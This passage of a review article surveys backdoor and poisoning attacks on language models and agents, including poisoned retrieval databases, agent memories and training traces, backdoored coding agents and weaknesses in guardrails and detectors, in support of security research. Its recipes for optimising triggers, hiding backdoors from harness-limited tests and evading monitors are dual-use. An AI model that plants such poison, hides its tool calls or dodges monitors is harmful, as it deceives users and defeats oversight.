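It's hard to see who could use this attack, because the attacker has to control the examples and also add the trigger to the user's question. Xiang and colleagues suggest a dishonest prompt-writing service, or someone who intercepts the prompt on its way to the model. But an interceptor who can edit every question could just tell the model to answer wrongly. A prompt-writing service can't edit the questions its customers type later. Its template could add the trigger to all of them, but then every answer would be wrong and customers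 would notice. The attack also depends on where the trigger appears. On one set of school maths problems, GPT-4 followed the false step 97% of the time with the trigger at the end of the question, but only 6% with it in the middle and 10% at the beginning. The model also prints the false step in its reasoning, so a user who reads it could spot the unexplained multiplication.

The researchers also tested a defence that scrambles the words of the reasoning in every example. It cut the attack's success rate on GPT-4 to 5.3% or less on five of the six tasks. It also cut the model's accuracy on the school maths problems from 91.2% to 53.5%, but accuracy on each of the two commonsense tasks fell by only 3.8 points. Xiang and colleagues consider the defence ineffective overall, which is fair for maths but too pessimistic for the commonsense questions.

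### Hidden instructions in customised chatbots

OpenAI and other companies let people build customised chatbots by writing instructions in plain language. Other people can use these chatbots or connect them to their own software, but can't read the instructions. *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a builder who adds a conditional instruction, such as to label all news on a certain topic as negative. This attacker is much easier to imagine than BadChain's, because builders normally control the prompt.

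Zhang and colleagues tested six models (Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku) on five text classification tasks, using a rare word, a sentence structure or a topic as the trigger. With the rare word, the attack succeeded every time on all six models in spam detection. On product reviews, success ranged from 29% with Mixtral to 100% with Claude 3 Haiku, depending on the target label. The larger commercial models generally followed the hidden instruction more reliably, as one would expect of models that are better at following instructions. When the instruction was to refuse to summarise any text containing the trigger, Mistral refused 27.5% of the time and the three commercial models refused every time.

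The topic trigger is the most relevant to users, because they supply it themselves. When the topic was a category of news, GPT-4 gave the attacker's label 93% to 100% of the time. When it was non-spam text messages, the rate was only 58.5% or 69%, depending on the label, and guessing would have given 50%. The researchers put this down to the models' difficulty in telling these messages from spam, which would stop them from recognising the trigger.

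Poisoning two of the four examples in the prompt, without adding an instruction, gave success rates of 40% to 53% on a task with two labels, about what chance would give. The written instruction gave 90% to 100% on the same task.

The hidden instruction mostly had little effect on normal use. Zhang and colleagues call the effect negligible, but Claude 3's accuracy at detecting spam fell from 94.3% to 83.5% with one of the target labels.

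The platform can read the instructions even if users can't, so it could check them. The researchers inserted a backdoor instruction into 198 real prompts from OpenAI's store and had language models examine each sentence. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 caught every backdoor, but wrongly flagged 5.8% and 7.7% of the clean prompts respectively. Zhang and colleagues call this impractical, because 5.8% of the platform's roughly three million chatbots would be 174,000 false alarms. But a platform could use the check to choose which chatbots to examine more closely, without banning every one it flags.

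A more serious weakness is that the inserted instructions were plainly worded, whereas a real attacker would disguise them. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) assumes an attacker who does this systematically, querying the target model and refining the instruction until it works and passes security checks. This counts as optimisation because a procedure searches for the wording of the poison.

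Users can do little to protect themselves. Zhang and colleagues tried adding a sentence to each input that told the model to ignore the special instruction. Against the rare-word trigger on GPT-3.5, this only reduced the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 98.5%, even though the sentence named the heading the attacker had put the instruction under.

### Planting documents for a chosen question

An attacker who targets retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) controls only a few of the documents that might end up in the prompt, whereas someone who builds a chatbot controls the whole prompt. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) assume that the attacker picks a question and a false answer and can add a few texts to the database, but can't read the rest of the database or query the language model.

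A typical RAG system converts the question and every stored text into vectors, then retrieves the texts whose vectors are most similar to the question's. Zou and colleagues derive two conditions that a planted text must meet. The system has to retrieve it for the chosen question (the retrieval condition), and the language model has to give the false answer after reading it (the generation condition). These conditions can conflict, because a copy of the question would be easy to retrieve but wouldn't mislead the model, while a convincing lie might not resemble the question closely enough to be retrieved. They therefore build each text from two parts, an opening $S$ that gets it retrieved and a passage $I$ that misleads the model.

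To write $I$, the attacker asks a language model for a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer. The attacker then gives the model this passage along with the question, and starts again if the model doesn't produce the false answer. The method doesn't use gradients, and it usually took one to three attempts.

The method for $S$ depends on the attacker's access. Without access to the retriever, the component that fetches the texts, they simply use the question itself as the opening. With access to its weights, they look for the opening that makes the text as similar to the question as possible:

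$$S=\arg\max_{S'}\;\text{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\,f_T(S'\oplus I)\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the parts of the retriever that turn questions and texts into vectors, and Sim measures how similar two vectors are. The search starts from the question and replaces tokens using gradients, much like the trigger searches described earlier. It takes about 26 seconds per text.

The researchers planted five texts for each of 100 questions per dataset, and the system retrieved five texts per question. The table shows how often PaLM 2 gave the false answer, in percent. The column for the passage alone gives results for planted texts with no opening.

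| Dataset | Texts in the database | Passage alone | Question as the opening | Opening found by gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 69 | 97 | 97 |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 57 | 91 | 90 |

The gradient search made no useful difference. Across eight language models and three datasets, the opening it produced had a higher success rate than a copy of the question in 11 combinations, a lower rate in 10 and the same rate in 3, and both versions averaged about 94%. Zou and colleagues say that the attack was more effective in most cases when it had access to the retriever, but this isn't true of these success rates. The search got slightly more of the planted texts retrieved than copying the question did, but the researchers suspect that replacing tokens sometimes damaged the meaning of the text. On HotpotQA, even the false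 passage with no opening always worked.

PoisonedRAG is one of the three attacks that ELBA-Bench cites as evidence for "optimized learning paradigms". The attack is formulated as an optimisation problem, but the version without retriever access solves it by writing a false passage and putting the target question in front of it. The two baselines that used only gradient search, with no readable false passage, succeeded at most 3% of the time.

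The size of the database also matters little, because a planted text competes only with the texts closest to the chosen question. When the researchers repeated the attack on 21 million passages from Wikipedia, it still worked 91% to 100% of the time. The number of texts that the system retrieves matters much more. With five planted and five retrieved, the model usually received only planted texts, and its instructions were to answer from what it received, so a model that followed them correctly would give the false answer.

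### More realistic retrieval systems, and defences

Retrieving more texts weakens the attack, because the prompt then contains more clean texts alongside the planted ones. When the system retrieved 50 texts, five of them planted, the success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41% for the simple version of the attack and 43% for the optimised one. These rates are still high, and an attacker can respond by planting more texts.

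*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only if the poisoned texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. This is consistent with a success rate of 41%, because many of the 45 honest texts may not have contained the answer. The attack therefore works better on obscure questions, which few honest documents answer, than on questions like who runs a famous company. The same paper proposes CorruptRAG, an attack in which the planted claim also affects the answers to related questions.

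Zou and colleagues tested the attack on two RAG systems with more advanced designs. One trains the model to decide when to use retrieved texts and to criticise its own answers, and the other grades the texts before using them. The attack still succeeded 70% to 87% of the time. Both systems try to keep the retrieved texts relevant, but the planted texts are relevant as well as false, and it is much harder to check whether a text is true.

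The attack was less effective against an agent that could search the database several times before answering, succeeding 72%, 58% and 52% of the time on the three datasets. This may be because the agent wrote its own search queries, so the planted texts no longer matched them word for word. However, rewording the user's question before the search helped much less. When the planted texts opened with the original question, rewording lowered the success rates from 97%, 99% and 91% to 87%, 93% and 79%.

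Filters did no better. The planted texts read like normal prose, so a perplexity filter would have to discard many legitimate texts to catch them. Removing exact duplicates had no effect because the language model had written each text differently. *RevPRAG* (2024) proposes looking for signs of poisoning in the language model's internal activations instead of in the wording. In principle this could catch fluent false texts that a text filter misses, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a company using a closed model through an API doesn't have.

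Keeping the planted texts out would be better, but the difficulty depends on the database. Zou and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues' estimate for Wikipedia, but that estimate is for periodic snapshots, so it applies much less to a system that reads the live site. A company that indexes only its own documents faces a threat mainly from insiders, while a system that searches the open web will retrieve pages that anyone can publish.

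In each of these cases, the user asks an ordinary question, the system retrieves the planted texts, and the user may see only the answer. If the system cites its sources, a careful user could check them, but would find a planted passage that supports the answer.

### A trigger that retrieves the poison

PoisonedRAG requires the attacker to know the question in advance. This is a problem when the target is an agent that keeps records of past tasks and retrieves similar ones as examples, because the attacker can't predict every request. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, instead search for a trigger that makes almost any request retrieve the poison. They add a few false records to the agent's memory, each consisting of an ordinary request with the trigger in it and a harmful action as the solution. The search solves

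$$\min_{\tau}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{uni}}(\tau)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cpt}}(\tau)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathcal{L}_{\text{tar}}(\tau)\le\eta_{\text{tar}},\;\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{coh}}(\tau)\le\eta_{\text{coh}}$$

where $\tau$ is the trigger. The retriever represents each request as a point in a space of vectors. The uniqueness loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{uni}}$ gets smaller as requests with the trigger move away from ordinary requests, and the compactness loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cpt}}$ gets smaller as they move closer to each other. Minimising the two together gives triggered requests a region of their own, which also contains the false records. The constraints require that the trigger makes the model likely to choose the harmful action, and that the request still reads fairly naturally.

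The attacker needs the weights of a retriever and the ability to add records to the memory. The retriever can be different from the victim's, because the triggers also worked on other retrievers, including a closed one from OpenAI.

Chen and colleagues planted 20 false entries in a driving agent's memory of 23,000 records, 4 in a question-answering agent's memory of 10,000 passages and 2 in a health-records agent's memory of 700 records. The abstract gives an average success rate of over 80% with less than 0.1% of the memory poisoned. But the attack achieved its final effect, such as a collision, in only 62.6% of tests. The higher figure, 81.2%, is the share of tests in which everything the agent retrieved was poisoned. The poisoned share of the health-records agent's memory was also above 0.1%, at nearly 0.3%.

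Optimising the trigger clearly helps. With GPT-3.5 and one type of retriever, the health-records agent retrieved only poisoned records in 98.9% of tests with the optimised trigger, compared with 11.2% with BadChain's trigger. For the driving agent, the figures were 80.0% and 43.2%. Leaving out the uniqueness loss reduced the rate from 65.5% to 25.5% for the question-answering agent. An arbitrary phrase doesn't reliably move a request to a new region of the retriever's embedding space, so the attacker has good reason to search for one that does. PoisonedRAG could work without a search only because the attacker already knew the question.

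The evidence that the optimised trigger leads to more harm is weaker. In one test of the question-answering agent with BadChain's trigger, the agent retrieved nothing but poison 1.2% of the time and never took the harmful action in those cases, yet the attack's final success rate was 45.1%. Some of these successes may have come from partly poisoned retrievals. But the agent got only 51% of the questions right without any attack, so many of the successes were probably ordinary mistakes. Chen and colleagues give no final success rate for agents without an attack, so we can't subtract those mistakes. The result for the health-records agent with GPT-3.5 is more convincing. That agent retrieved the poison almost every time and nearly always chose the harmful action afterwards, and the action had its intended effect in 58.3% of tests.

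In one published defence, the model answers the question from each retrieved text separately, and the answers are then combined so that a few bad texts can't determine the final answer. Chen and colleagues argue that this would fail against AgentPoison, because all the retrieved records are usually poisoned. The same objection applies to PoisonedRAG when all five retrieved texts are planted. Filtering by perplexity or rewording the request didn't stop AgentPoison, which still had final success rates of 47% to 62% on the two agents tested.

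Someone still has to put the trigger in the request, because a nurse looking up a patient won't type it by chance. The attacker therefore needs to use the agent directly or find a way to insert text into other people's requests. In their tests, the researchers add the trigger themselves.

### Memories that outlast the conversation

An attacker may not need access to the memory at all, because many agents write to it themselves. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, describes the process in two steps. When session $t$ ends, the agent updates its memory from $M_{t-1}$ to $M_t$ using the record of the session, $h_t$. Before the next session, it retrieves whatever seems relevant to the new request $x_{t+1}$:

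$$M_t=U(M_{t-1},h_t)\qquad\qquad c_{t+1}=\rho(M_t,x_{t+1})$$

where $U$ is the writing process, $\rho$ is the retrieval process and $c_{t+1}$ is the text that enters the new session. The attacker changes only something the agent observes during one session, such as the result of a tool call. The observation is part of $h_t$, so the agent may save it in $M_t$ and retrieve it in later sessions, which may then add to the damage. The attacker doesn't touch the user's requests, the operator's instructions or the memory software.

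The security company Forcepoint demonstrated an attack on the memory of a travel assistant, as described in ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* The attacker publishes a web page that looks like travel advice but contains hidden text. A browser tool converts the page to plain text, including the hidden part, which the assistant saves as a useful fact. When the user later asks for travel advice, the assistant recommends the attacker's fake company. Unlike an ordinary prompt injection, which ends with the session, this one remains until somebody deletes the memory. This single demonstration makes the attack plausible but doesn't show how often real assistants would save such text. Forcepoint recommends scoring each memory for risk before the agent stores it, and rejecting the riskiest or asking the user to confirm them.

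Researchers at the University of Calgary studied the delay between an attack on an agent's memory and its effects. One of them describes the study in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*. They examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory, of four kinds: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Some were hard to tell from normal behaviour for much of the interaction. Evaluations that checked one step at a time could miss slow drift and backdoor triggering in particular, because their effects appeared only in later interactions.

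The 2,614 figure counts simulations, not successful attacks, and doesn't measure how common memory poisoning is outside the laboratory. The finding about delay matters for testing agents, because a false note that certain requests already have approval has no effect until such a request arrives. A test that ends with the session in which the agent saved the note will miss the problem. Starting a new conversation, the obvious remedy when a chatbot behaves oddly, doesn't help either.

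### Is "backdoor" the right word?

Xiang et al., Zhang et al. and Chen et al. call their attacks backdoors. Zou et al. call theirs "knowledge corruption" and contrast it with backdoor attacks, which they associate with poisoned training data.

The argument for the broader use of "backdoor" is that a poisoned context can behave like a poisoned model. Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that they hadn't targeted. The planted texts were retrieved for fewer than 1% of these questions and changed at most 0.4% of the answers. A developer running general tests would therefore see nothing wrong, as with a backdoor in the weights.

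Poisoned text needs different remedies from a backdoor in a model's weights. Replacing the model with a clean copy doesn't fix a poisoned database, and inspecting the weights will find nothing. The text can simply be deleted, unlike a backdoor in the weights, and deleting it removes the problem completely. People with access can also read the poisoned text, if they think to look.

The objection that a planted document may contain no hidden condition applies to PoisonedRAG and Forcepoint's fake travel company, but not to BadChain, AgentPoison or the customised chatbots.

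An attack's name is a poor guide to the danger it poses to users. BadChain and AgentPoison have the most obvious triggers, so an ordinary user is unlikely to set them off. Planted documents and false memories can take effect when someone asks a normal question, and that person may never see the text that decided the answer. A customised chatbot whose trigger is a topic also affects users who have done nothing unusual and can't read its instructions.

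## Backdoors in agents that run commands

An agent acts on its own output, so a backdoor can make it delete a file or send out private data before anyone reads that output, whereas a chatbot's false answer does no harm until somebody acts on it.

### From trigger to action

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that tells the model which tools it has, carries out its requests and returns the results. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, a study of coding agents, write the loop as

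$$a_k=f_\theta(c_k),\qquad o_k=E(a_k),\qquad c_{k+1}=c_k\oplus(a_k,o_k)$$

where $c_k$ is the model's context at step $k$, $a_k$ is the action that the model $f_\theta$ chooses, and $o_k$ is the result when the harness executes it ($E$). The action and its result then join the context for the next step. A trigger can therefore arrive in $o_k$, in something the agent fetched for itself.

Suppose a programmer has downloaded a backdoored model and asks an agent that runs on it to find the unfinished items noted in a code repository. One of the files contains the trigger, perhaps because the attacker contributed to the project. When the agent searches the files, the trigger enters its context with the search results. The model then issues two tool calls, one that continues the search and one that the attacker chose. The harness checks that both have a valid format and runs them. The agent reports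 what it found and doesn't mention the attacker's call.

The harness has worked correctly throughout. Its format check can confirm that a command is a string in the right field, but not whether the user would want to run it. Syros and colleagues note that the harness often has the same privileges as the user, in which case the command can access any file the user can open.

Restrictions on the agent could stop a backdoor attack at several points. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft advises having a person approve the riskiest tool calls, such as running commands or changing permissions. Approval can stop a harmful command before it runs, provided the person reads what they are approving. An isolated sandbox lets the command run but keeps it away from the rest of the computer. Limits on outbound network traffic can stop a command from sending data out or fetching more code. Microsoft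 also advises giving an agent only the permissions it needs, which limits the files and accounts it can reach.

These measures can work even if the defender doesn't know the trigger. But permissions can't easily block an action that is part of the agent's job. A coding agent's sandbox has to contain the project it is editing, and an email assistant has to be able to send email. The length-triggered backdoor described earlier tried to use an email-sending tool.

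### Three ways to poison an agent's training

Developers train agents on traces, which are records of what an agent observed and did at each step of a task. Human demonstrations are expensive, so developers often have a strong "teacher" model attempt the tasks and then fine-tune a cheaper "student" on the results. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested three attacks on this process:

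- In direct poisoning, the attacker supplies some of the traces. Each poisoned one shows an agent meeting the trigger and then sending private information to the attacker's server.
- With a backdoored base model, the attacker publishes a model that already has the backdoor, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean data.
- In environment poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output. The teacher follows them while collecting traces, and its mistake becomes a training example for the student.

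In all three, the attacker has to know which tools the agent will have, because a call to a tool that doesn't exist does nothing. This information is often public.

Boisvert and colleagues used two common benchmarks. In τ-Bench, agents use tools to serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline, and in WebArena, they carry out tasks on websites. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tasks in which the agent calls the data-sending tool with the attacker's address.

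For direct poisoning on τ-Bench, with 4,000 clean training examples, adding 40 poisoned examples had no effect. Adding 80 gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.0%, but adding 100 gave 97.1%. A jump that steep suggests that the threshold depends on the details of the training run, so 100 shouldn't be taken as a general figure. On WebArena, with 45,000 clean examples, the attack began to have some effect at 225 poisoned examples, and the ASR reached 99.1% at 454.

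Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned examples on τ-Bench, the ASR was 47.0% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 99.7% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The choice of trigger mattered more. On WebArena, at a poisoning rate of 5%, the ASR was 98.2% with a trigger made of natural text and 8.4% with a random string of the same length. Raising the rate to 25% increased the random string's ASR to 59.0%, but the agent then completed only 11.4% of its tasks, down from 21.6%. Rare strings also failed as triggers in some of the fine-tuning attacks on chatbots.

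The backdoored base models were trained with much higher poisoning rates, 50% for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena. This is realistic because an attacker who trains the model can use as much poisoned data as they like. After further training on up to 5,000 clean examples, the ASR on τ-Bench was still above 90%. Those examples mostly showed generic tool use, and only 70 came from the airline tasks on which the researchers tested the model. WebArena was a stricter test of whether the backdoor would persist, because the clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data, but the ASR stayed at 100%.

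### When a prompt injection becomes training data

Environment poisoning, the paper's new idea, requires the least access. For WebArena, a 70-billion-parameter teacher model browsed pages that contained hidden instructions. Other copies of the model labelled the traces and discarded those that made little sense as attempts at a task, but 1,242 poisoned examples remained, making up 2.3% of the final training set. After fine-tuning, the student model followed the hidden instructions 91.65% of the time. On τ-Bench, where the attacker controlled the output of one tool, it followed them every time.

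The trigger in these tests was the injected instruction itself, so prompt injection alone might explain the results. To check, Boisvert and colleagues gave the same text to the student model before fine-tuning. It worked 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena, so the poisoned training made an existing weakness much worse. This attack differs somewhat from a backdoor with an innocent-looking trigger, because the attacker still has to get an explicit instruction in front of the finished agent, and a prompt-injection filter might catch it.

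The paper also describes the poisoned data as looking beneficial, because fine-tuning on it raised the share of tasks completed from 22.6% to 43.8% on τ-Bench and from 0.6% to 16.3% on WebArena. Those gains are relative to a model with no fine-tuning. Developers expect fine-tuning to help, so they would learn more by comparing the poisoned model with one fine-tuned on clean data. The researchers made this comparison for direct poisoning, and the poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as the clean ones.

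### How the defences performed

Boisvert and colleagues first screened the training data with four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe text. None flagged more than 8% of the directly poisoned examples. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged 7.8% of the poisoned τ-Bench examples. It also flagged 51.8% of the clean ones, because customer service tasks contain many addresses and card numbers.

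Environment poisoning leaves the injected instruction in the data, so it should be easier to spot. On the web data, a guardrail called AprielGuard caught 69.3% of the poisoned examples (about 860) with no false alarms, which would leave about 380. Boisvert and colleagues argue that the attack would still succeed because more than 225 would remain. But the attack only began to have an effect at 225, and 380 is fewer than the 454 that gave an ASR of 99.1%. A developer who received that many alarms would also probably investigate rather than just delete the flagged examples. Reading a few of them would reveal the injected text, and a simple search would find the rest.

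The researchers' pessimism is better supported on τ-Bench, where the highest detection rate was 20.8%. GPT-OSS-Safeguard achieved that rate, but it also flagged half of the clean data. Two lightweight guardrails that monitored the finished agents as they ran made little difference on either benchmark.

Using OpenAI's GPT-5 models to judge the agents' actions gave erratic results. The table shows the percentage of attacks each model caught and the percentage of harmless cases it flagged by mistake.

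| Judge | WebArena, caught | WebArena, false alarms | τ-Bench, caught | τ-Bench, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89.1 | 0.0 | 87.5 | 59.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 89.2 |
| GPT-5 | 29.1 | 0.0 | 23.1 | 34.3 |

Boisvert and colleagues attribute the gap between the benchmarks to context. Sending data to a server is often a normal part of a task, so a judge has to know what the user wanted and what the agent has already done. The need for context doesn't explain why the full GPT-5 missed 71% of the attacks on WebArena while its smallest version missed 11%. A company that chose its judge based on one benchmark could get a very different result on its own tasks.

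The weight-based detector, Watch the Weights, subtracts the base model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model and finds the few directions in which training changed the model most. It then measures how strongly each new input activates those directions, and flags inputs whose activation falls outside the range measured on clean data. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and 100% of harmless WebArena tasks, so its detection rate doesn't show that it can distinguish attacks from harmless tasks.

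According to the paper, the detector failed because the clean data used to set its normal range differed from the test tasks. This explanation is plausible for τ-Bench, where airline tasks were rare in the calibration data, but less convincing for WebArena, where the researchers calibrated the detector on 10,000 traces from the same environment. Like the file comparison recommended against Lazarus, the method also needs clean original weights to subtract.

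### When reinforcement learning rewards the backdoor

After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers often improve agents with reinforcement learning. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, describes a backdoor that becomes much stronger during reinforcement learning, even though that training is clean.

The poisoned supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data taught two models, the open-weight Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's commercial Claude Haiku 4.5, to call an "oracle", a tool under the attacker's control. After SFT, the attack success rate was between 0% and 0.2%, so a tester would have seen almost nothing. The attacker didn't change the reinforcement learning data or the reward function, but after reinforcement learning the rate was 40% to 98% on inputs like those in the training set and 13% to 30% on held-out tests.

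The attacker can set up the oracle to return correct answers every time, and a correct answer earns a reward. The arithmetic is easiest to see in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm that Syros and colleagues use in their own experiments. For each task the model makes a group of attempts, and GRPO gives attempt $g$, with reward $r_g$, an advantage of

$$\hat{A}_g=\frac{r_g-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

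Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a hard problem. One calls the oracle and is correct, and one of the seven unaided attempts is also correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The attempt that calls the oracle therefore gets about +1.73, while the unaided attempts average about −0.25, so the update pushes the model towards calling the oracle. The model then calls it more often, so the algorithm has more such calls to reward.

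This also explains how the habit can grow from a very low starting rate. At a rate of 0.1%, a model calls the oracle about ten times in 10,000 attempts, which may be enough to start the process. If it never called the oracle, there would be nothing to reward. Training also doesn't reinforce the habit on problems that the model always solves, because every attempt gets the same reward. The backdoor should therefore spread fastest on tasks that are difficult for the model, which are the tasks developers most want to train on.

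The lower figures on held-out tests suggest that the model learned the habit partly for particular kinds of task. But even 13% would matter to users, because a request to the oracle presumably contains the question and any private material sent with it.

Zhang found that the oracle's responses during training could also instil biases, such as a preference for a brand, that remained when the deployed model made no tool calls. Blocking the tool at deployment would therefore be too late to prevent these biases. Blocking it during reinforcement learning should work better, since the attack needs the oracle to answer while the model is being trained.

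Traditional guard models didn't flag this mechanism. Language models acting as auditors reached a precision of only 4.5%, even after repeated improvements to their prompts, so about 21 of every 22 alarms were false. Zhang recommends monitoring a model's behaviour during and after reinforcement learning. Counting how often the model calls each tool might be a good start, because a jump from almost no calls to thousands should stand out.

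Other experiments found no such amplification. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) put backdoored agents of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters through clean SFT and then 150 steps of reinforcement learning. In one setting, the ASR went from 8% to 7% in the 3-billion model, stayed at 20% in the 7-billion model, and went from 7% to 8% in the 30-billion model. The larger increases came in another setting, from 6% to 12% in the 30-billion model and from 34% to 42% in a 7-billion model with a backdoor designed to persist. There were 100 matching clean tests, which suggests that each figure is based on about 100 triggered tests. If so, both increases could be due to chance. The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned in pretraining also kept almost the same ASR through reinforcement learning.

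The difference probably depends on whether the attacker's action helps with the task. Calling an oracle that knows the answer earns a reward, whereas running an unrelated command usually doesn't. If the trigger is also missing from the training tasks, the model never runs the command during training, so the algorithm can't penalise it either. On this evidence, we shouldn't expect clean reinforcement learning to remove a backdoor, but it strengthens one mainly when the attacker's action earns a reward.

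### Coding agents in real harnesses

Syros and colleagues used reinforcement learning as part of the attack. Their attacker controls all of the training and publishes the result as an improved open-weight model, but cannot control who downloads it or which harness they run it in. The researchers backdoored Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are small enough to run on a programmer's own computer. They ran the models in three harnesses that programmers use: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source Pi.

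The attack first implants the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning on about 2,400 solved coding tasks plus poisoned examples. It then uses a short run of reinforcement learning on clean tasks to try to restore the ability that fine-tuning damaged. To test the attack, the researchers planted the trigger in five open-source repositories that weren't in the training data and gave the agent a harmless task. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent's command ran and had its intended effect.

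With one poisoned example for every four clean ones, the ASR in these unfamiliar repositories was 33% to 63%, depending on the model and the attacker's goal. With one for every two, it was 84% to 95%. On tasks like those in training, the ASR was at least 86% at both ratios, so a test limited to familiar tasks would have made the weaker attack look as effective as the stronger one.

Half of 2,400 is 1,200 poisoned examples, compared with the 100 that were enough on τ-Bench. Syros and colleagues conclude that a few poisoned traces won't reliably backdoor a modern coding agent. The two results are compatible because *Malice in Agentland* trained and tested its agents in the same simulated shop, and used older models that didn't reason at length before acting. An attacker who trains the model can supply a third of the total examples, which someone slipping examples into another company's dataset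 could hardly do.

Without the trigger, the models ran the attacker's command 5% of the time in one of the twelve main conditions and never in the other eleven.

The poisoned examples included reasoning in which the model acknowledged the trigger before acting on it. Without this reasoning, the ASR in unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. Defenders might therefore notice the backdoor by reading the agent's reasoning. However, Syros and colleagues cite other research in which poisoned models acted badly while their reasoning looked harmless, so this check may stop working.

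### Would a user notice the difference?

According to the abstract of *Kerkoporta*, backdoored models can outperform the clean baseline, which would give people a reason to download them. The table gives average scores on two coding benchmarks, TerminalBench-Lite and SWE-bench Verified, along with the ASR in unfamiliar repositories.

| Model | Version | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | ASR (%) |
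|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Clean | 31.0 | 42.9 | – |
| 4B | Backdoored, after SFT | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8 |
| 4B | Backdoored, after reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2 |
| 9B | Clean | 40.9 | 54.3 | – |
| 9B | Backdoored, after SFT | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1 |
| 9B | Backdoored, after reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8 |

Of the four comparisons, only the one for the smaller model on TerminalBench-Lite supports the claim. Even there, the clean model hadn't received the extra reinforcement learning, and might have improved as much or more if it had. The larger model barely recovered, ending 7 points below the clean version on SWE-bench Verified, about where SFT had left it.

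Syros and colleagues say the recovery makes up most or all of the loss. For the larger model, this depends on excluding runs that hit the time limit. With those runs excluded, the backdoored model scores within 1.3 points of the clean model on SWE-bench Verified and above it on TerminalBench-Lite. But the backdoored models ran out of time more often than the clean ones, and a user would count an agent that never finishes as a failure. Someone who compared the 9B model with the original would have a fair chance of noticing that it was worse, but the comparison wouldn't show why.

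The ASR also depended heavily on the harness. In Claude Code, where the poisoned examples came from, it was 97% for the smaller model and 91% for the larger. In Pi it was 74% and 77%, and in Codex, which has the model phrase its commands differently, it was 37% and 63%.

An attacker can also use the harness to hide a backdoor. In another experiment, the researchers made the backdoor depend on both the trigger and a tool that only Claude Code offers. The ASR was 62.8% and 95.0% with the tool present, and zero when they removed the tool or switched to Pi. A company that tested a downloaded model in a simplified harness could therefore include the trigger in its tests and still find nothing wrong. Syros and colleagues recommend testing a model in the harness where it will run. They also recommend checking where the model came from, screening its behaviour, running it in a sandbox and giving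 it only the tools it needs.

Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) give security teams the same warning in *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog. They say that poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can both lead to an attacker running code on a user's machine. Minnich and two others who worked on the post also worked on *Kerkoporta*, so the post shouldn't count as independent confirmation of that paper's results.

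### How close the tests come to real use

| Study | Models | What the attacker controls | How the researchers tested the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues | 3 to 32 billion parameters | some training traces, the base model, or pages and tools that a teacher uses | simulated customer service and web tasks |
| Zhang | Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | SFT data, and a tool that answers during reinforcement learning | inputs like the training data, and held-out tests |
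| Syros and colleagues | 4 and 9 billion parameters | the whole of fine-tuning | commands executed in real harnesses on real repositories |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion parameters | some pretraining documents | a search of the agents' answers for the command |

Most of these models are much smaller than the ones companies use for demanding work. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only commercial model in the table. The weight edits in *Lazare, veni foras* worked on models of up to 31 billion parameters, but they require write access to the model file.

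*Kerkoporta* has the most realistic tests, since the commands ran and had to take effect, but it gives the attacker the most control. Its results apply directly to a programmer who downloads a model fine-tuned by a stranger, and much less to a customer of a company that trains its own models. Attackers who poison web pages or pretraining documents have the least access, and the evidence about them comes from simpler tests.

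Environment poisoning would be the most worrying attack if it worked on the open web, because the attacker doesn't need direct access to the developer's data or model. In the experiments, though, the researchers placed the hidden instructions in pages the teacher was going to visit. A real attacker would have to guess where a developer's teacher will browse and control enough of those pages to supply hundreds of examples. That is easier if the developer collects traces on a few popular sites where anyone can post, or relies on a single outside tool the attacker has taken over.

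## What the comparative benchmarks measure

The attacks described so far are hard to compare because nearly every research group chose its own models, data and definition of success. A benchmark runs many attacks on the same models and measures them with the same tests, so it should be a better guide to whether optimised triggers beat hand-picked ones.

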